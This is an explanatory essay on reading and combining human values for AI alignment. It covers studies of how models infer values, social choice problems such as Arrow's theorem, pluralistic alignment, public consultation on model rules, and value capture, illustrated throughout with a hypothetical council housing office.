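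Khan and colleagues also examined a claim by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values lives in some countries above lives in others. When they made the model choose between countries, they too found a ranking. When they added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison, so all 11 countries scored the same. This undermines the claim that the model has a deep and settled preference. The forced choices are still informative, because some systems have to choose, such as one that ranks applicants for a single flat.

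The researchers also grouped 65 countries by six dimensions of culture, then tried to recover the groups from only some of the dimensions. With one or two, they did little better than chance, a result that applies to people as much as to models. If the office learned that residents of the harbour ward respect tradition, it still couldn't safely infer what they think about competition or authority.

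### What one reader sees in a post

People in the same country can see different values in the same sentence. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) had 1,079 Americans each rate 30 posts from the social network X. They scored each post from 0 to 6 on 19 values, such as humility, tradition and achievement, from a list by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. One post said roughly that not all disabilities are visible. Everyone who rated it saw concern for equality, and nobody saw tradition. They disagreed about humility, which some found strongly expressed because they read the post as a reminder not to judge others too quickly.

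For each post, the researchers compared the order in which two raters had ranked the 19 values.

| Compared with one person's ratings | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without special training | 0.165 |
| Another person | 0.201 |
| Average of the post's other raters | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o trained on posts that people agreed about | 0.294 |
| The trained model, adjusted to the individual | 0.334 |

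The low figures exaggerate the disagreement. Most scores were zero, so two people who each saw a faint trace of just one value, but a different one, would have a slightly negative correlation. If either person saw no values in a post, the correlation was undefined and the pair was excluded, even when both saw none and so agreed perfectly. Epstein and colleagues say the figures are useful only for comparison with each other.

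To adjust the model to individuals, the researchers first had 51 people rate the same 30 posts on every value. They turned the combinations of post and value that these people disagreed on most into 25 questions, which everyone in the main study answered. For each value, a second program combined the trained model's prediction with a person's 25 answers to predict how that person would rate a new post.

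The result was 66 per cent higher than the agreement between two people. About three-quarters of the total rise from 0.165 to 0.334 came from training GPT-4o on posts that people agreed about. The 25 answers added only 0.04, even though people often disagreed in this task. None of the questions asked about humility, yet the personal adjustment changed the predictions for humility more than those for any other value. How someone reads achievement or caring is apparently related to how they read humility.

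The ratings also depended on the raters' own values. For 8 of the 19 values, people who cared more about the value were more likely to see it in a post. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to collect one correct set of labels. However, the study measured only what people saw in posts. A system that can predict that a caseworker will see humility in an applicant's letter might still be unable to predict whether she would give him the flat.

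### A month of conversation

In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) asked 20 people to judge an AI system's account of their own values. The participants, all in their twenties and recruited through personal contacts, chatted for about a month with Day, a bot that ran on Claude Sonnet 4, and sent it an average of 159 messages each. Day's instructions told it to behave like a curious friend and did not mention values.

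In a long interview afterwards, participants first explored a map of topics and feelings that the system had extracted from their chats. Eighteen of the 20 agreed that the map represented their values accurately. Participants then read four answers to each of five questions, such as what responsibility the wealthy have to society, and rated how much each answer sounded like them, without knowing where it came from. Each of the four answers came from a different version of the system. One used the participant's chats, one used their scores on a survey of Schwartz's 19 values, one used random values, and one tried to represent the participant's opposite.

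On a scale from 1 to 6, answers to the participants' own questions scored 4.83 when based on the chats and 4.62 when based on the survey scores. On the question about wealth, the survey version scored slightly higher. A month of chats therefore improved the answers very little over the 19 survey scores, although participants liked the personal details in the chat version, such as a fear of heights. Answers based on random values scored 3.70, perhaps because people rarely object to a pleasant general answer. Those based on the imagined opposites scored 2.27.

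Finally, the system filled in the 57-question values survey on each participant's behalf. It gave the same answer as the participant 30 per cent of the time and came within one point 64 per cent of the time. The second figure is only 14 percentage points better than a system that always answered 4 would achieve if people used all six options equally often. When participants compared two unlabelled charts of their values, 15 of the 20 preferred the one based on their own survey answers.

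The participants found several kinds of mistake:

- The system treated silence as indifference. It gave one man 2 out of 6 for caring about his country's security, partly because the subject had never come up, whereas he had given himself 5.
- It read too much into small details. Another man had mentioned a cheap but good kebab, and the system used this as evidence that he didn't care about being wealthy.
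- It confused feelings that look alike from outside. A woman had described herself as embarrassed to exist, so the system concluded that avoiding shame in front of others was extremely important to her. She said she didn't much care what other people thought.

The man who had given himself 5 for national security began to think the system was right after reading its explanation. Changing his survey answer to 2 would have raised the measured agreement without the system learning anything about him. Yun and colleagues warn that a fluent explanation can persuade people of things they don't believe, and they describe their results as evidence of what people perceive, not of what the system understands.

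But self-reports are not a perfect standard either. One participant found that she had misread some survey questions, which the system had answered as she would have if she had understood them. Another rated her concern for nature at 5, saw that the system had given her 2, and admitted that she did very little for nature. The system also correctly gave a third participant 5 for national security, which he had never discussed, based on his strategy games, his reading about AI risk and his plans to study law.

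By the end, 13 of the 20 believed that AI can understand human values, and 7 believed that it can have them. The sample is too small and too unusual to show what most people would conclude. The list of errors is more useful than the vote, because the housing office could make all of them. An applicant who never mentions her neighbour in an interview may care about him more than about anything she does mention.

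### Whose round it is

Most of these tests concern strangers, people in general, or one person alone. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason to expect relationships to be harder. "Appropriateness", the paper's term for the sense of what to say and do in a particular setting, changes between the office and the family dinner table.

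On this account, norms govern behaviour among strangers. A norm exists when a community regularly shows approval of some behaviour or disapproval of the alternative, and no individual can change it alone. Between friends or relatives, appropriate behaviour also depends on their shared history. If one friend bought the last round in a pub, the other should buy the next. Two people may insult each other affectionately in words that neither would accept from anyone else. A manager and an employee may both understand that the employee can leave early on Fridays to collect her child, whatever her contract says.

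A model can learn that friends in British pubs take turns buying drinks, but working out whose turn it is requires the history of the two people involved. Either of them can also change the arrangement overnight. One betrayal may make many familiar jokes and favours inappropriate. Text from millions of strangers is therefore good evidence about widely shared norms but weak evidence about an arrangement between two people.

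Much of what matters between the widower and his neighbour would never be written down. Suppose he looked after her children for two winters while she worked nights. She owes him something, although neither would call it a debt, and this is partly why she made her promise. When she told him about the flat across town, he said, "Don't you worry about me." A recording would capture his words and perhaps his tone, but a listener would also need to know how he has talked about his troubles for the past ten years to tell whether he was releasing her from the promise or asking her to stay.

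Leibo and colleagues think missing context explains many failures of current systems. A chatbot has only the information users give it about who they are and why they are asking. Its safest course is to be bland, which is why chatbots often sound like corporate helplines. The researchers expect that models could use more context without retraining if developers put it in the prompt. Their paper doesn't test this theory, but this part of it is plausible, since models already handle many situations well when someone describes the relevant facts.

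Many commercial chatbots now remember their users, which fills some of the gap. But a memory of one person's conversations contains only that person's side of each relationship. Personalization has a similar limit, because one user's preferences do not determine how anyone else will take a remark. A system with ten years of messages would have far more evidence about the promise, but it would also have many more trivial details to mistake for evidence.

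### When there is nothing yet to record

Better access could reveal the debt, the promise and the tone of voice, because these exist before anyone records them. Other gaps would remain even if the office had recorded everything.

Suppose the widower's daughter moves back to town and starts visiting him. He and the neighbour may not have thought about whether the neighbour still has to keep her promise. They will work it out when she misses a Sunday and he is hurt, is relieved or doesn't notice. Until then, neither of them has an answer for an AI system to extract.

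In some cases, someone like the widower must already be disposed to react in a certain way, so the answer exists and is merely hard to read. But his reaction may depend on whether she asks him first and how she puts it, and she hasn't decided that yet. A good model might still predict the outcome, but the prediction would not release her from the promise, because only the two of them can do that. If the office acted on it and moved her across town, she and the widower would lose the chance to settle the matter themselves.

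There is no sharp line between missing data and unsettled meaning, and an interview can create the answer it was meant to collect. If a caseworker asks the widower whether he needs his neighbour, he may say no out of pride, and the neighbour may then feel free to leave.

In *Alignment is social*, the economist and legal scholar Gillian Hadfield (2025) argues that norms are the changing result of how members of a group behave and what they punish. She thinks AI developers mostly treat values as data they can extract from people's heads or as text, such as a constitution, that they can put into a model, and that both pictures are mistaken. A written constitution can require "due process", but the phrase means little without courts that decide who may argue, what counts as evidence and what happens when judges disagree.

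An audience member asked Hadfield whether each person carries a model of these norms that developers could extract. She agreed that people do, but said they use it to predict norms that keep changing. A system that stored the model and stopped observing would soon be out of date. Her example was mask-wearing during the COVID-19 pandemic, when what people considered acceptable changed very quickly.

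Hadfield wants developers to aim for "normative competence", a newcomer's ability to work out a group's norms by watching it. Newcomers should pay particular attention to what people punish, since this reveals rules that nobody could guess from general principles. Hadfield calls some of these silly rules, because they do nothing directly for anyone's welfare. For instance, a building might ban hanging out washing on Sundays, and a new tenant might learn this when a neighbour tuts at her on the stairs. Hadfield's laboratory has been testing whether AI agents that attend to punishment are better at detecting such rules when they join a group. In her talk, she described the experiments but gave no results.

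Hadfield claims that anyone could work out the norms of any human community in any period. That seems too optimistic, since immigrants can take years to do it, often with neighbours explaining things to them. Stored knowledge is also more useful than her argument might imply, because many norms last for decades. But models have been poor at judging which way norms have moved over twenty years, which supports her main point. A machine needs fresh observations as well as stored knowledge, and her argument does not rule out a machine using such observations.

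Friendships are harder to observe than groups. Leibo and colleagues point out that third parties enforce norms, whereas friends have to enforce their own arrangements. A tenant who hangs out washing on a Sunday gets complaints from the whole building. If the neighbour breaks her promise to the widower, the only sign may be that he takes a little longer to answer the door.

### What more context would cost

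Hadfield's newcomer learns by being around. A machine can learn this way only if somebody gives it messages, recordings or regular reports, and the most useful information is often the most private.

Leibo and colleagues cite research in which automated filters gave many posts by drag queens high toxicity scores, because the writers used words that are usually insults as terms of affection. A filter that knew who was writing, and for whom, could avoid this mistake. But it would have to know or guess that the writer was a drag queen, and the writer might not want a company to record that. Leibo and colleagues list age, gender, race, social identity and the type of place a user is in as sensitive context. A system with such information can easily learn to discriminate, and it can also identify people.

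They recommend the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity, which holds that privacy depends on whether information is shared in a way that suits its setting. Suppose the widower has told his neighbour that he fell twice in the bath. Telling the housing office would be truthful and relevant, and could strengthen her case for staying. But he told a friend, not his landlord, and the office might decide that he can no longer live alone.

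Seventy per cent of the participants in Yun and colleagues' study said that they did not feel uneasy about seeing an analysis of their conversations, but 17 of the 20 worried that companies would use the technology to build profiles of people's values. One participant had also discussed her mother's politics, and another had described his roommate's habits, so the system could build rough profiles of people who had never agreed to take part.

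Epstein and colleagues tested a more modest method that requires less personal information. They adjusted their model to each person using 25 answers about social media posts, and did not need anyone's age, race or private messages. But they warn that a system that predicts which values people see in a message could also help advertisers and campaigners target them. Their method also sent posts to OpenAI. A platform could avoid that by running a model on its own computers, as the researchers in St. Louis did with the records of homeless households, though they could only use small models.

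People who badly need a flat can't easily refuse when an office asks for their messages, and the office may take a refusal as a sign that they have something to hide. It could instead let applicants decide what to tell it, and ask the widower before recording anything about him. It would then miss promises that people are too proud to mention or don't realise matter. A council could reasonably prefer those mistakes to keeping a file on everyone's friendships, and some of what its residents value would then stay illegible to the system because they wanted to keep it private.

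## Political disagreement and attempts to combine values, 2022 to 2026

Suppose every resident told the housing office everything it wanted to know, and its system understood all of it, including the promises, the unspoken debts and how strongly each person felt about the allocation rules. The office would still have to decide what to do when residents cared about different things.

### A vote that goes in a circle

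A council asks residents which of three criteria should come first when households compete for a flat. The residents fall into three groups of equal size.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young families | Need | Waiting time | Local ties |
| Long-standing applicants | Waiting time | Local ties | Need |
| Harbour families | Local ties | Need | Waiting time |

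Need beats waiting time by two to one, because the young families and the harbour families both rank need higher. Waiting time beats local ties by two to one, and local ties beat need by two to one. Whichever criterion the council adopts, there is another that two-thirds of its residents would prefer.

The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. It gives a lot of power to whoever decides the order of the votes. If the council first votes between need and waiting time, and then puts the winner against local ties, local ties win. If it starts with waiting time against local ties, need wins. If it starts with local ties against need, waiting time wins. The result changes even though nobody has changed their mind. The system has already read every ranking correctly, so reading them more accurately would not help.

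### What Arrow proved

The cycle comes from voting on two options at a time, so the council might look for a better method. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that every method has some fault of this kind. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets it out, when there are more than two options, no method of turning people's rankings into a collective ranking can meet all of these conditions:

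- It works whatever rankings people turn out to have.
- It always produces a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking puts that option higher.
- There is no "dictator", a person whose preferences the collective ranking always follows.
- The collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two against each other.

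Arrow regarded these conditions as value judgements, so a designer can drop one. The first condition is unnecessary when people's rankings are structured in certain ways. Suppose the council is deciding only how many points to award for each year of waiting. If every resident has a favourite number, and likes other numbers less the further they are from it, the median resident's favourite will never lose a majority vote. But weighing need, waiting time and local ties together involves more than one dimension, so this result may not hold.

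Relaxing the second condition is less promising than it looks. The mildest change would allow a collective preference in which A ties with B and B ties with C, yet A beats C. Allan Gibbard showed that any method that allows this but keeps Arrow's other conditions gives every member of some group a veto.

Many methods break the last condition. One is the Borda count, which ranks options by their average support and which companies in effect use when they train a reward model. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that one consequence of breaking this condition is that near-copies of an option can change the winner.

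Suppose 60 per cent of residents rank need above waiting time and 40 per cent do the reverse, so need wins. Then somebody adds a third option, "waiting time, counted in months", and everyone ranks it just below "waiting time". Need still gets 60 per cent against each of the other two options. Waiting time gets 40 per cent against need but 100 per cent against its near-copy, so its average is 70 per cent and it now comes first. A language model can produce dozens of paraphrases of one answer, so the number of them in the training data can affect which answer the company's chatbot learns to favour.

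Developers can also change the voting rule without noticing. Many of them replace people's split verdicts on each pair of answers with the majority's verdict before training. Halpern and colleagues point out that this swaps the Borda count for the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win.

The rule used to combine people's preferences can determine which option wins. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) gives an example in which 23 voters rank three options. B wins under plurality voting, with nine first choices. A wins a run-off against B by 12 votes to 11, and C wins under the Borda count.

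Arrow also assumed that rankings are the only information available. A perfect reader would know how strongly people felt as well, so suppose the system scores from 0 to 10 how much each group would value each criterion. These scores fit the rankings that produced the cycle.

| | Need | Waiting time | Local ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young families | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Long-standing applicants | 1 | 10 | 5 |
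| Harbour families | 9 | 3 | 10 |
| Total | 20 | 18 | 15 |
| Lowest score from any group | 1 | 3 | 0 |

If a 5 means the same for everyone, the office can add up the scores, and the cycle disappears. Arrow doubted that such comparisons between people make sense. But even if a machine could make them perfectly, the council would still have to choose how to use them. Need has the highest total, but a council that wants to protect whichever group does worst would choose waiting time. The system could ask residents whether to go by the total or by the group that does worst, but they may disagree about that too.

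Even if an AI could read everyone's values perfectly, somebody would have to pick a rule for combining what people want, and the rule would favour some of them over others. That choice, rather than Arrow's theorem, is the obstacle. The theorem also does not show that voting is hopeless, since many sets of preferences contain no cycle and councils routinely use imperfect rules despite their faults.

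### The cost of agreement

Residents could also try talking until they agree. In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) studied how much communication that might take. Nayebi's model has *N* agents, some human and some AI, and *M* objectives. Each objective gives every possible situation a score from 0 to 1. The agents start with different beliefs about which situation they are in, then exchange messages until, with high probability, their estimates of each score differ by at most a small amount ε.

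In the conference version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2026), Nayebi proves that in the worst case the number of bits they must exchange grows at least in proportion to

M × N² × log(1/ε)

With 3 objectives (M) and 10 agents (N), M × N² is 300. Doubling the objectives raises it to 600, and doubling the agents instead raises it to 1,200. Requiring agreement to within 0.01 rather than 0.1 doubles the logarithm.

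Most of the assumptions are generous. The agents reason perfectly, have unlimited computing power, never lie, and send messages that always arrive intact. If they have limited computing power and have to learn about the world from samples, rare situations can make the number of steps they need grow exponentially with the number of possible situations. In one of Nayebi's examples, two such agents with a single objective would need far more steps than there are atoms in the universe. Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is intractable and that developers should seek agreement on a short list, starting with AI systems that let people correct them and switch them off.

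The formula alone is less alarming than that conclusion, because a requirement that grows in proportion to the number of objectives is manageable for three objectives, or three hundred. It becomes impossible to meet if people need a separate objective for every situation they might face, which is Nayebi's worst case. A commenter on *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility*, a post about the result, suggested that a language model might learn most of what it needs to know about human values from its training text. Nayebi replied that the lower bound applies wherever the bits come from. The commenter accepted this but pointed out that the training text supplies about 10¹⁵ bits and that some bits are much easier to obtain than others. Information that people have already written down does cost developers far less than information they have to collect.

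This kind of agreement also differs from political agreement. Nayebi proves that agents who are all estimating the same scores will reach agreement if they exchange enough messages. But two residents may agree on every fact about two households and still disagree about whether need or waiting time should come first, and further messages might never settle that. The council doesn't need them to agree, because it can hold a vote, which takes one short message from each resident.

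### Three ways to be pluralistic

Some researchers have given up looking for one answer that represents everybody. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), by Taylor Sorensen and colleagues, defines three ways a model could reflect a range of values when asked, for example, whether a family in greater need should go ahead of one that has waited nine years.

- An *Overton pluralistic* model gives all the reasonable answers. It might explain the case for need, the case for keeping faith with people who have queued, and why some residents think both matter less than local ties. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of views that a society treats as acceptable.
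- A *steerable* model answers from whatever perspective it is told to adopt, such as the council's published scheme.
- A *distributional* model gives each answer as often as the population does. Two-thirds of residents in the cycle put need above waiting time, so it would say yes two-thirds of the time.

An Overton model would be useful at a public meeting, but it doesn't decide who gets a flat, and somebody has to judge which answers are reasonable. If the office let a distributional model decide cases, it would be running a lottery weighted by public opinion. A steerable model can give a caseworker a definite answer because the council has already made the political choices.

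Present methods only partly achieve these aims. In the dissertation *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, Sorensen (2025) found that the usual training for turning a text predictor into a helpful assistant makes it less pluralistic, in that it becomes worse at adopting other people's judgements and at matching the spread of opinion in a population. A different training method, using more than 40 datasets, improved several kinds of pluralism and made models better at following instructions.

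Sorensen also summarised individuals in short descriptions of the values that could explain their past judgements. These descriptions kept more than 70 per cent of the information in the past judgements that was useful for predicting new ones. Grouping people by these descriptions predicted their judgements far better than sorting them into the same number of demographic groups. This suggests that the office would learn more by asking residents what they care about than by looking up their age and ward.

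*VITAL* (2025) tested all three kinds of pluralism on questions about health and found that plain prompting did better than a purpose-built system in which several models represent different communities. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains a single small model to give the range of views.

Another problem with steering is that a model may reach an organisation's usual decisions through different reasoning. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) found a type of decision for which models were about equally accurate but differed greatly in how closely their reasoning matched the organisation's policy. The housing office could therefore check a year of allocations, find nothing wrong, and still have a system that weighs waiting time much more heavily than the council intended. The mistake would show up when unusual applicants arrived.

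### Asking the public

Someone has to choose which values a steerable model follows, and AI companies have mostly made that choice themselves. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. Anthropic turned the most widely supported proposals into a "collective constitution" and trained a model on it. About half of the ideas in the collective constitution also appeared in the one Anthropic had written itself.

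The exercise used Polis, a website designed to find statements with support across different camps, an approach known as bridging. Suppose a town has one camp of 60 people and another of 40. Everyone in the larger camp supports "local ties should come first", and nobody in the smaller one does. "The council should explain its decisions" has the support of 33 people in the larger camp and 22 in the smaller. Local ties would win a simple count by 60 votes to 55, but bridging ranks the statement about explanations higher because 55 per cent of each camp support it. This protects the smaller camp from a rule it opposes. However, the winning statement doesn't help anyone decide who gets a flat, and bridging often avoids the question that divides people most.

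Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) argue in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* that the collective constitution was too vague. People agreed, for example, that AI should always do the right thing and that it should be fun. Two people can vote for the same statement and mean quite different things by it.

Their alternative is a *moral graph*. A chatbot interviews people about a particular situation, such as a Christian girl asking for advice about an abortion. It tries to get beyond slogans like "pro-choice" to what each person would pay attention to when giving advice, and writes this on a "values card". One participant wanted to encourage the girl to make her own choice without imposing any other agenda, and another wanted to help her find people in her life with more experience. Participants then compare pairs of cards and say which is wiser in that situation. The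 graph records the situations, cards and comparisons.

In a trial that put three deliberately divisive questions to a representative sample of 500 Americans, 89.1 per cent of participants felt well represented. About as many thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value wasn't voted the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked highest, although the researchers had not specified who counted as an expert.

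This level of satisfaction is impressive for such questions, but it may be largely because they were about advice. A chatbot can both encourage the girl to make up her own mind and suggest that she talk to her grandmother, whereas the office cannot give one flat to two households. Klingefjord and colleagues concede that their method is less suitable when one side can win only if the other loses. Comparing cards in pairs can also produce a cycle, just as comparing criteria did. The trial ended with the graph, and training a model on it was left for later work.

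Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, helps small groups find a position they can share. Each member writes down an opinion on a political question. A language model drafts several group statements, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system uses a voting rule to combine the predicted rankings, shows the group the winning statement, and revises it after members criticise it. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues reported experiments with 5,734 people in *Science* in 2024. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and group members' views tended to move closer together.

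The machine is a real advance on a survey because people can respond to what it writes. But its advantage over human mediators was modest, and a statement that everyone can accept may leave out what they disagree about. For example, any group of residents would probably accept "Need and waiting time both matter."

In 2025, OpenAI took the more conventional approach of surveying more than 1,000 people around the world about how its models should behave, then compared their answers with its Model Spec. Respondents mostly agreed with the document, and the company changed some of the parts they disagreed with. As with the collective constitution, the company decided what to ask and which answers to act on, so participants could influence its decisions but not overrule them.

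### Keeping the reasons

All of these exercises have to record what people say in some form, and the form affects what a machine can do with it. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, describe how more of what a person values can be lost at each step as it passes through institutions. Someone joins a social network because they want meaningful connection. The recommendation system records how long they spend scrolling, the company counts them as a daily active user, and investors see quarterly revenue.

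Preferences have a similar weakness. One person may want limits on speech to protect people's dignity, while another opposes them because open argument helps people find the truth. The two can discuss these reasons. A preference ranking records only that one puts moderation above free speech and the other does the reverse, as if their disagreement were a matter of taste. A record of choices also can't distinguish what someone values from what they choose because of addiction or social pressure.

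Writing values down as ordinary text keeps more information, but Edelman and colleagues object that a text can contain anything, including political slogans, and that its structure doesn't show how to apply it to a new case. They propose *thick models of value*, which would represent a value together with what it is for, how it supports other values, and where it applies. They compare these models to a grammar, which limits what counts as a sentence without determining what people say.

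A housing office's points form might record that an applicant refused a flat, and a text might include the council's statement that it respects community. A thick record would include her reason for refusing, which is that she wants to stay near the widower because he relies on her. It would also record that this matters to her as part of keeping her word, and that it would stop mattering if he moved in with his daughter. The system could then look for other flats from which she could reach him easily, and if he moved, it could detect that her reason for staying had gone.

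Knowing people's reasons can help with political conflicts too. Suppose the long-standing applicants support allocating flats by waiting time because they want to know that their turn will come. The council could allocate most flats by need and promise that nobody will wait more than ten years. It would not have found that compromise from a ranking of the three criteria alone.

Politics would still enter a system built on thick models, because these models have to separate values from fads, prejudices and compulsions, and people fight about where those lines fall. A harbour family may sincerely describe local ties as loyalty to neighbours, while a newcomer in the hill ward may hear the phrase as a polite way of keeping people like her out. To decide whether "local ties" belongs in the model as a value, its designers would have to take a side or record both interpretations. Edelman and colleagues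 describe the approach as still mostly theoretical, so nobody yet knows how much of this a working system could do.

### Aligned with whom

LaCroix, who had argued that alignment depends on language, has since argued that it is mainly a problem of governance. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) separates three problems: the machine's objective may be a poor stand-in for the real one, people may be unable to see what the machine is doing, and the people it affects may want different things. Fixing one may not fix the others and can make them worse. For instance, if the housing office consults more groups, writing a single objective for the system becomes harder.

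On this account, it makes no sense to call a system aligned without saying with whom. A ranking system could do exactly what the council wants while treating applicants badly. LaCroix wants institutions to keep asking whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and with what trade-offs, and to give the people it affects a way to contest the answers. He expects the problem to grow as systems become more general and serve more people. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, was comparatively easy to align because its task is narrow and few people disagree about what it should do.

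van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, reach a similar view from robotics. They think full alignment is impossible, partly because whoever chooses the values may not represent everyone and because values change. They compare the problem to building a playground. Children will fall, so the builder limits the height of the climbing frame and puts something soft underneath. In the same way, they want the remaining risk of harm from a misaligned system to be limited, justified and open to reassessment.

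LaCroix is right that no technical method can decide whose interests should count. But good governance doesn't remove the need to read each case well. If the file never mentions the neighbour's promise, even an appeal panel with perfect authority may get her case wrong. His framework also doesn't settle how much weight a council should give applicants who can't vote in its elections, and people disagree about such questions when they design institutions.

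A more basic complaint is that researchers rarely explain what they mean by values. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on value alignment from 2016 to 2024. They found that 79 per cent neither defined nor described values, 82 per cent used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 91 per cent didn't refer to any specific group of people whose values a system should follow. Only 3 per cent described values "thickly", as part of the lives of the people who hold them.

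The sample probably exaggerates the dominance of preferences. Smart and colleagues started with four famous papers, three of them about training models on human preferences or feedback, and collected others that cited them. The papers were also hard to judge. Pairs of readers agreed about 75 per cent of the time on whether a paper defined value, which was only modestly better than chance because most papers clearly didn't. They agreed 53 per cent of the time on whether a description was thick or thin. The sample also ends before most of the work on pluralism.

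The complaint still has force. A researcher can build a useful system without a theory of value, but someone who measures only preferences can't tell whether they were a good stand-in for values. The same review found papers that replaced human participants with simulated ones because people were slow or expensive. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) mentions a dataset of this kind, which uses 1,500 artificial personas to study pluralism. Simulated residents can help test software, but they can't reveal a value that the model simulating them has missed, or consent to a housing policy.

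### Making up a town's mind

Arrow's theorem and the Borda count both start from preferences that people already have. Some critics of alignment would object that political values aren't fully formed before political debate begins, so there is nothing yet for an AI system to read.

Suppose the council holds a meeting about local ties. Most residents arrive believing that people "from here" should have some priority. Then a care worker stands up. She has looked after half the pensioners in the harbour ward for six years, but commutes from another town because she can't afford to live in this one. Most of the audience had never considered whether someone like her is from here. Some decide that working in the town counts, others that this would let everyone qualify, and a few begin to doubt that local ties should matter at all. A survey the week before would have recorded support for "local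 ties", but not what residents would come to mean by it.

The trials offer some evidence for this view, since in both of them a record of participants' views made at the start would have been out of date by the end. Participants in the moral graph study said they left with a clearer idea of what mattered to them, so the interview may have helped form their values as well as record them. In the Habermas Machine trial, group members moved closer to agreement as they discussed the machine's statements.

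But the views people hold before a meeting are still views, and many don't change. A man who has waited nine years will probably want waiting time to count whatever the care worker says. People's reactions to new arguments are also partly predictable, and the Habermas Machine depends on such predictions. A good model might well have foreseen that someone would ask about commuters and that the group would split. It could not reliably foresee a result that depends on who speaks first, or on a deal two groups make in the car park afterwards.

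The objection shows that an AI system would have to consult the town again after its debate and shouldn't treat an early survey as final. It doesn't show that political values are permanently illegible. Once the town has decided that six years of work makes someone local, the system can read that decision as well as a newcomer could.

As with the promise between the neighbours, though, a correct prediction could not replace the decision. The people who lost would have little reason to accept a result that the office imposed without a meeting.

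### Leaving the dispute open

A system can represent a dispute without settling it. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argued that machines making high-stakes decisions about people should not maximise a single objective. One alternative is a partial ordering, which can leave some options unranked, as with midwifery and cabinetmaking. Another is to assign probabilities to several complete rankings.

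Suppose three households want the same flat, and the office scores them from 0 to 10.

| Household | Need | Waiting time | Local ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| B | 6 | 9 | 4 |
| C | 5 | 1 | 3 |

Household A scores higher than C on everything, so C should not get the flat however the council weighs the criteria. A comes first if the council prioritises need or local ties, and B if it prioritises waiting time. The system could report this, so that the caseworker can rule out C and see which political question the choice between A and B depends on.

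*The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that keeping values separate only postpones the problem of combining them, because a system that acts must eventually pick one option. It can apply weights, which assumes that the values have a common measure. It can break the tie arbitrarily, but then its choice doesn't reflect anyone's values. Or it can ask a person every time, which is impractical for a system that makes many decisions. The argument draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure, so no set of weights could be the correct one.

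That objection is serious for a machine presented as having found the right answer by itself, but weaker for one that works for a council. Councillors can vote for a set of weights without believing they have found the true value of a year of waiting relative to an overcrowded bedroom. The system could then apply those weights to hundreds of cases without another vote. Residents might reasonably choose a lottery for tied cases, even though it is arbitrary in one sense. Caseworkers could then concentrate on the few applications that the scheme didn't anticipate.

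The office could also keep the record of the dispute after the vote, including the groups that lost and their reasons. If the long-standing applicants lost because everyone expected the council to build more flats, and it built none, they would have good grounds to reopen the question. The record would help them only if residents still cared about what the points were supposed to measure, rather than the points themselves.

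## How people change to fit what is measured, from school rankings to AI

After ten years of a points scheme, everyone in the housing office may use "need" to mean whatever earns points. C. Thi Nguyen calls this value capture. The reverse-alignment argument depends on it, so it matters how often value capture happens and whether it lasts. The best-known cases involve rankings and gadgets that don't use AI. Experiments with AI are more recent, and most lasted minutes or days.

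### How a score takes over

*Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) defines the term by three conditions. A person or group has values that are rich, subtle or still forming. Their surroundings, often an institution, present an explicit version of one of those values, usually simplified and often numerical. That version then comes to dominate their reasoning, and they don't adapt it to their own circumstances.

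Nguyen opens with a relative who toured Europe with two friends who wore Fitbits, wristbands that count steps. She had looked forward to museums, operas and long dinners, but her friends refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they were short of their daily goal. Nguyen guesses that they never consciously ranked steps above art or friendship, but they had a clear number for steps and nothing comparable for an evening with a friend.

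People can use a number as a target without value capture. Someone who feels stiff after years at a laptop can aim for 10,000 steps a day, check after three months whether she feels any better, and drop the target if she doesn't. She is still judging the target by her own idea of health. Value capture starts when she stops checking. Nguyen has heard many people say that they bought a Fitbit for their health and realised years later that they had forgotten about their health.

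She may also still say, sincerely, that many aspects of health matter to her, while basing all her actual choices on her step count. Nguyen calls this "application capture". Researchers could miss it because a questionnaire about her values would show no change.

Numbers appeal to people partly because they are easy to take in. Psychologists have found that people are more likely to believe a claim when it is easy to process, even if the only difference is a clearer font. Numbers also spare people some difficult thinking. Nguyen, who has written a book on games, compares this to the relief of playing a game, where everybody knows what counts as winning. Numbers are also easy to defend. A manager, a councillor and a judge can all follow a caseworker's reason if it is "they scored 84", but not if it is "you'd have to meet them", even when the caseworker is right.

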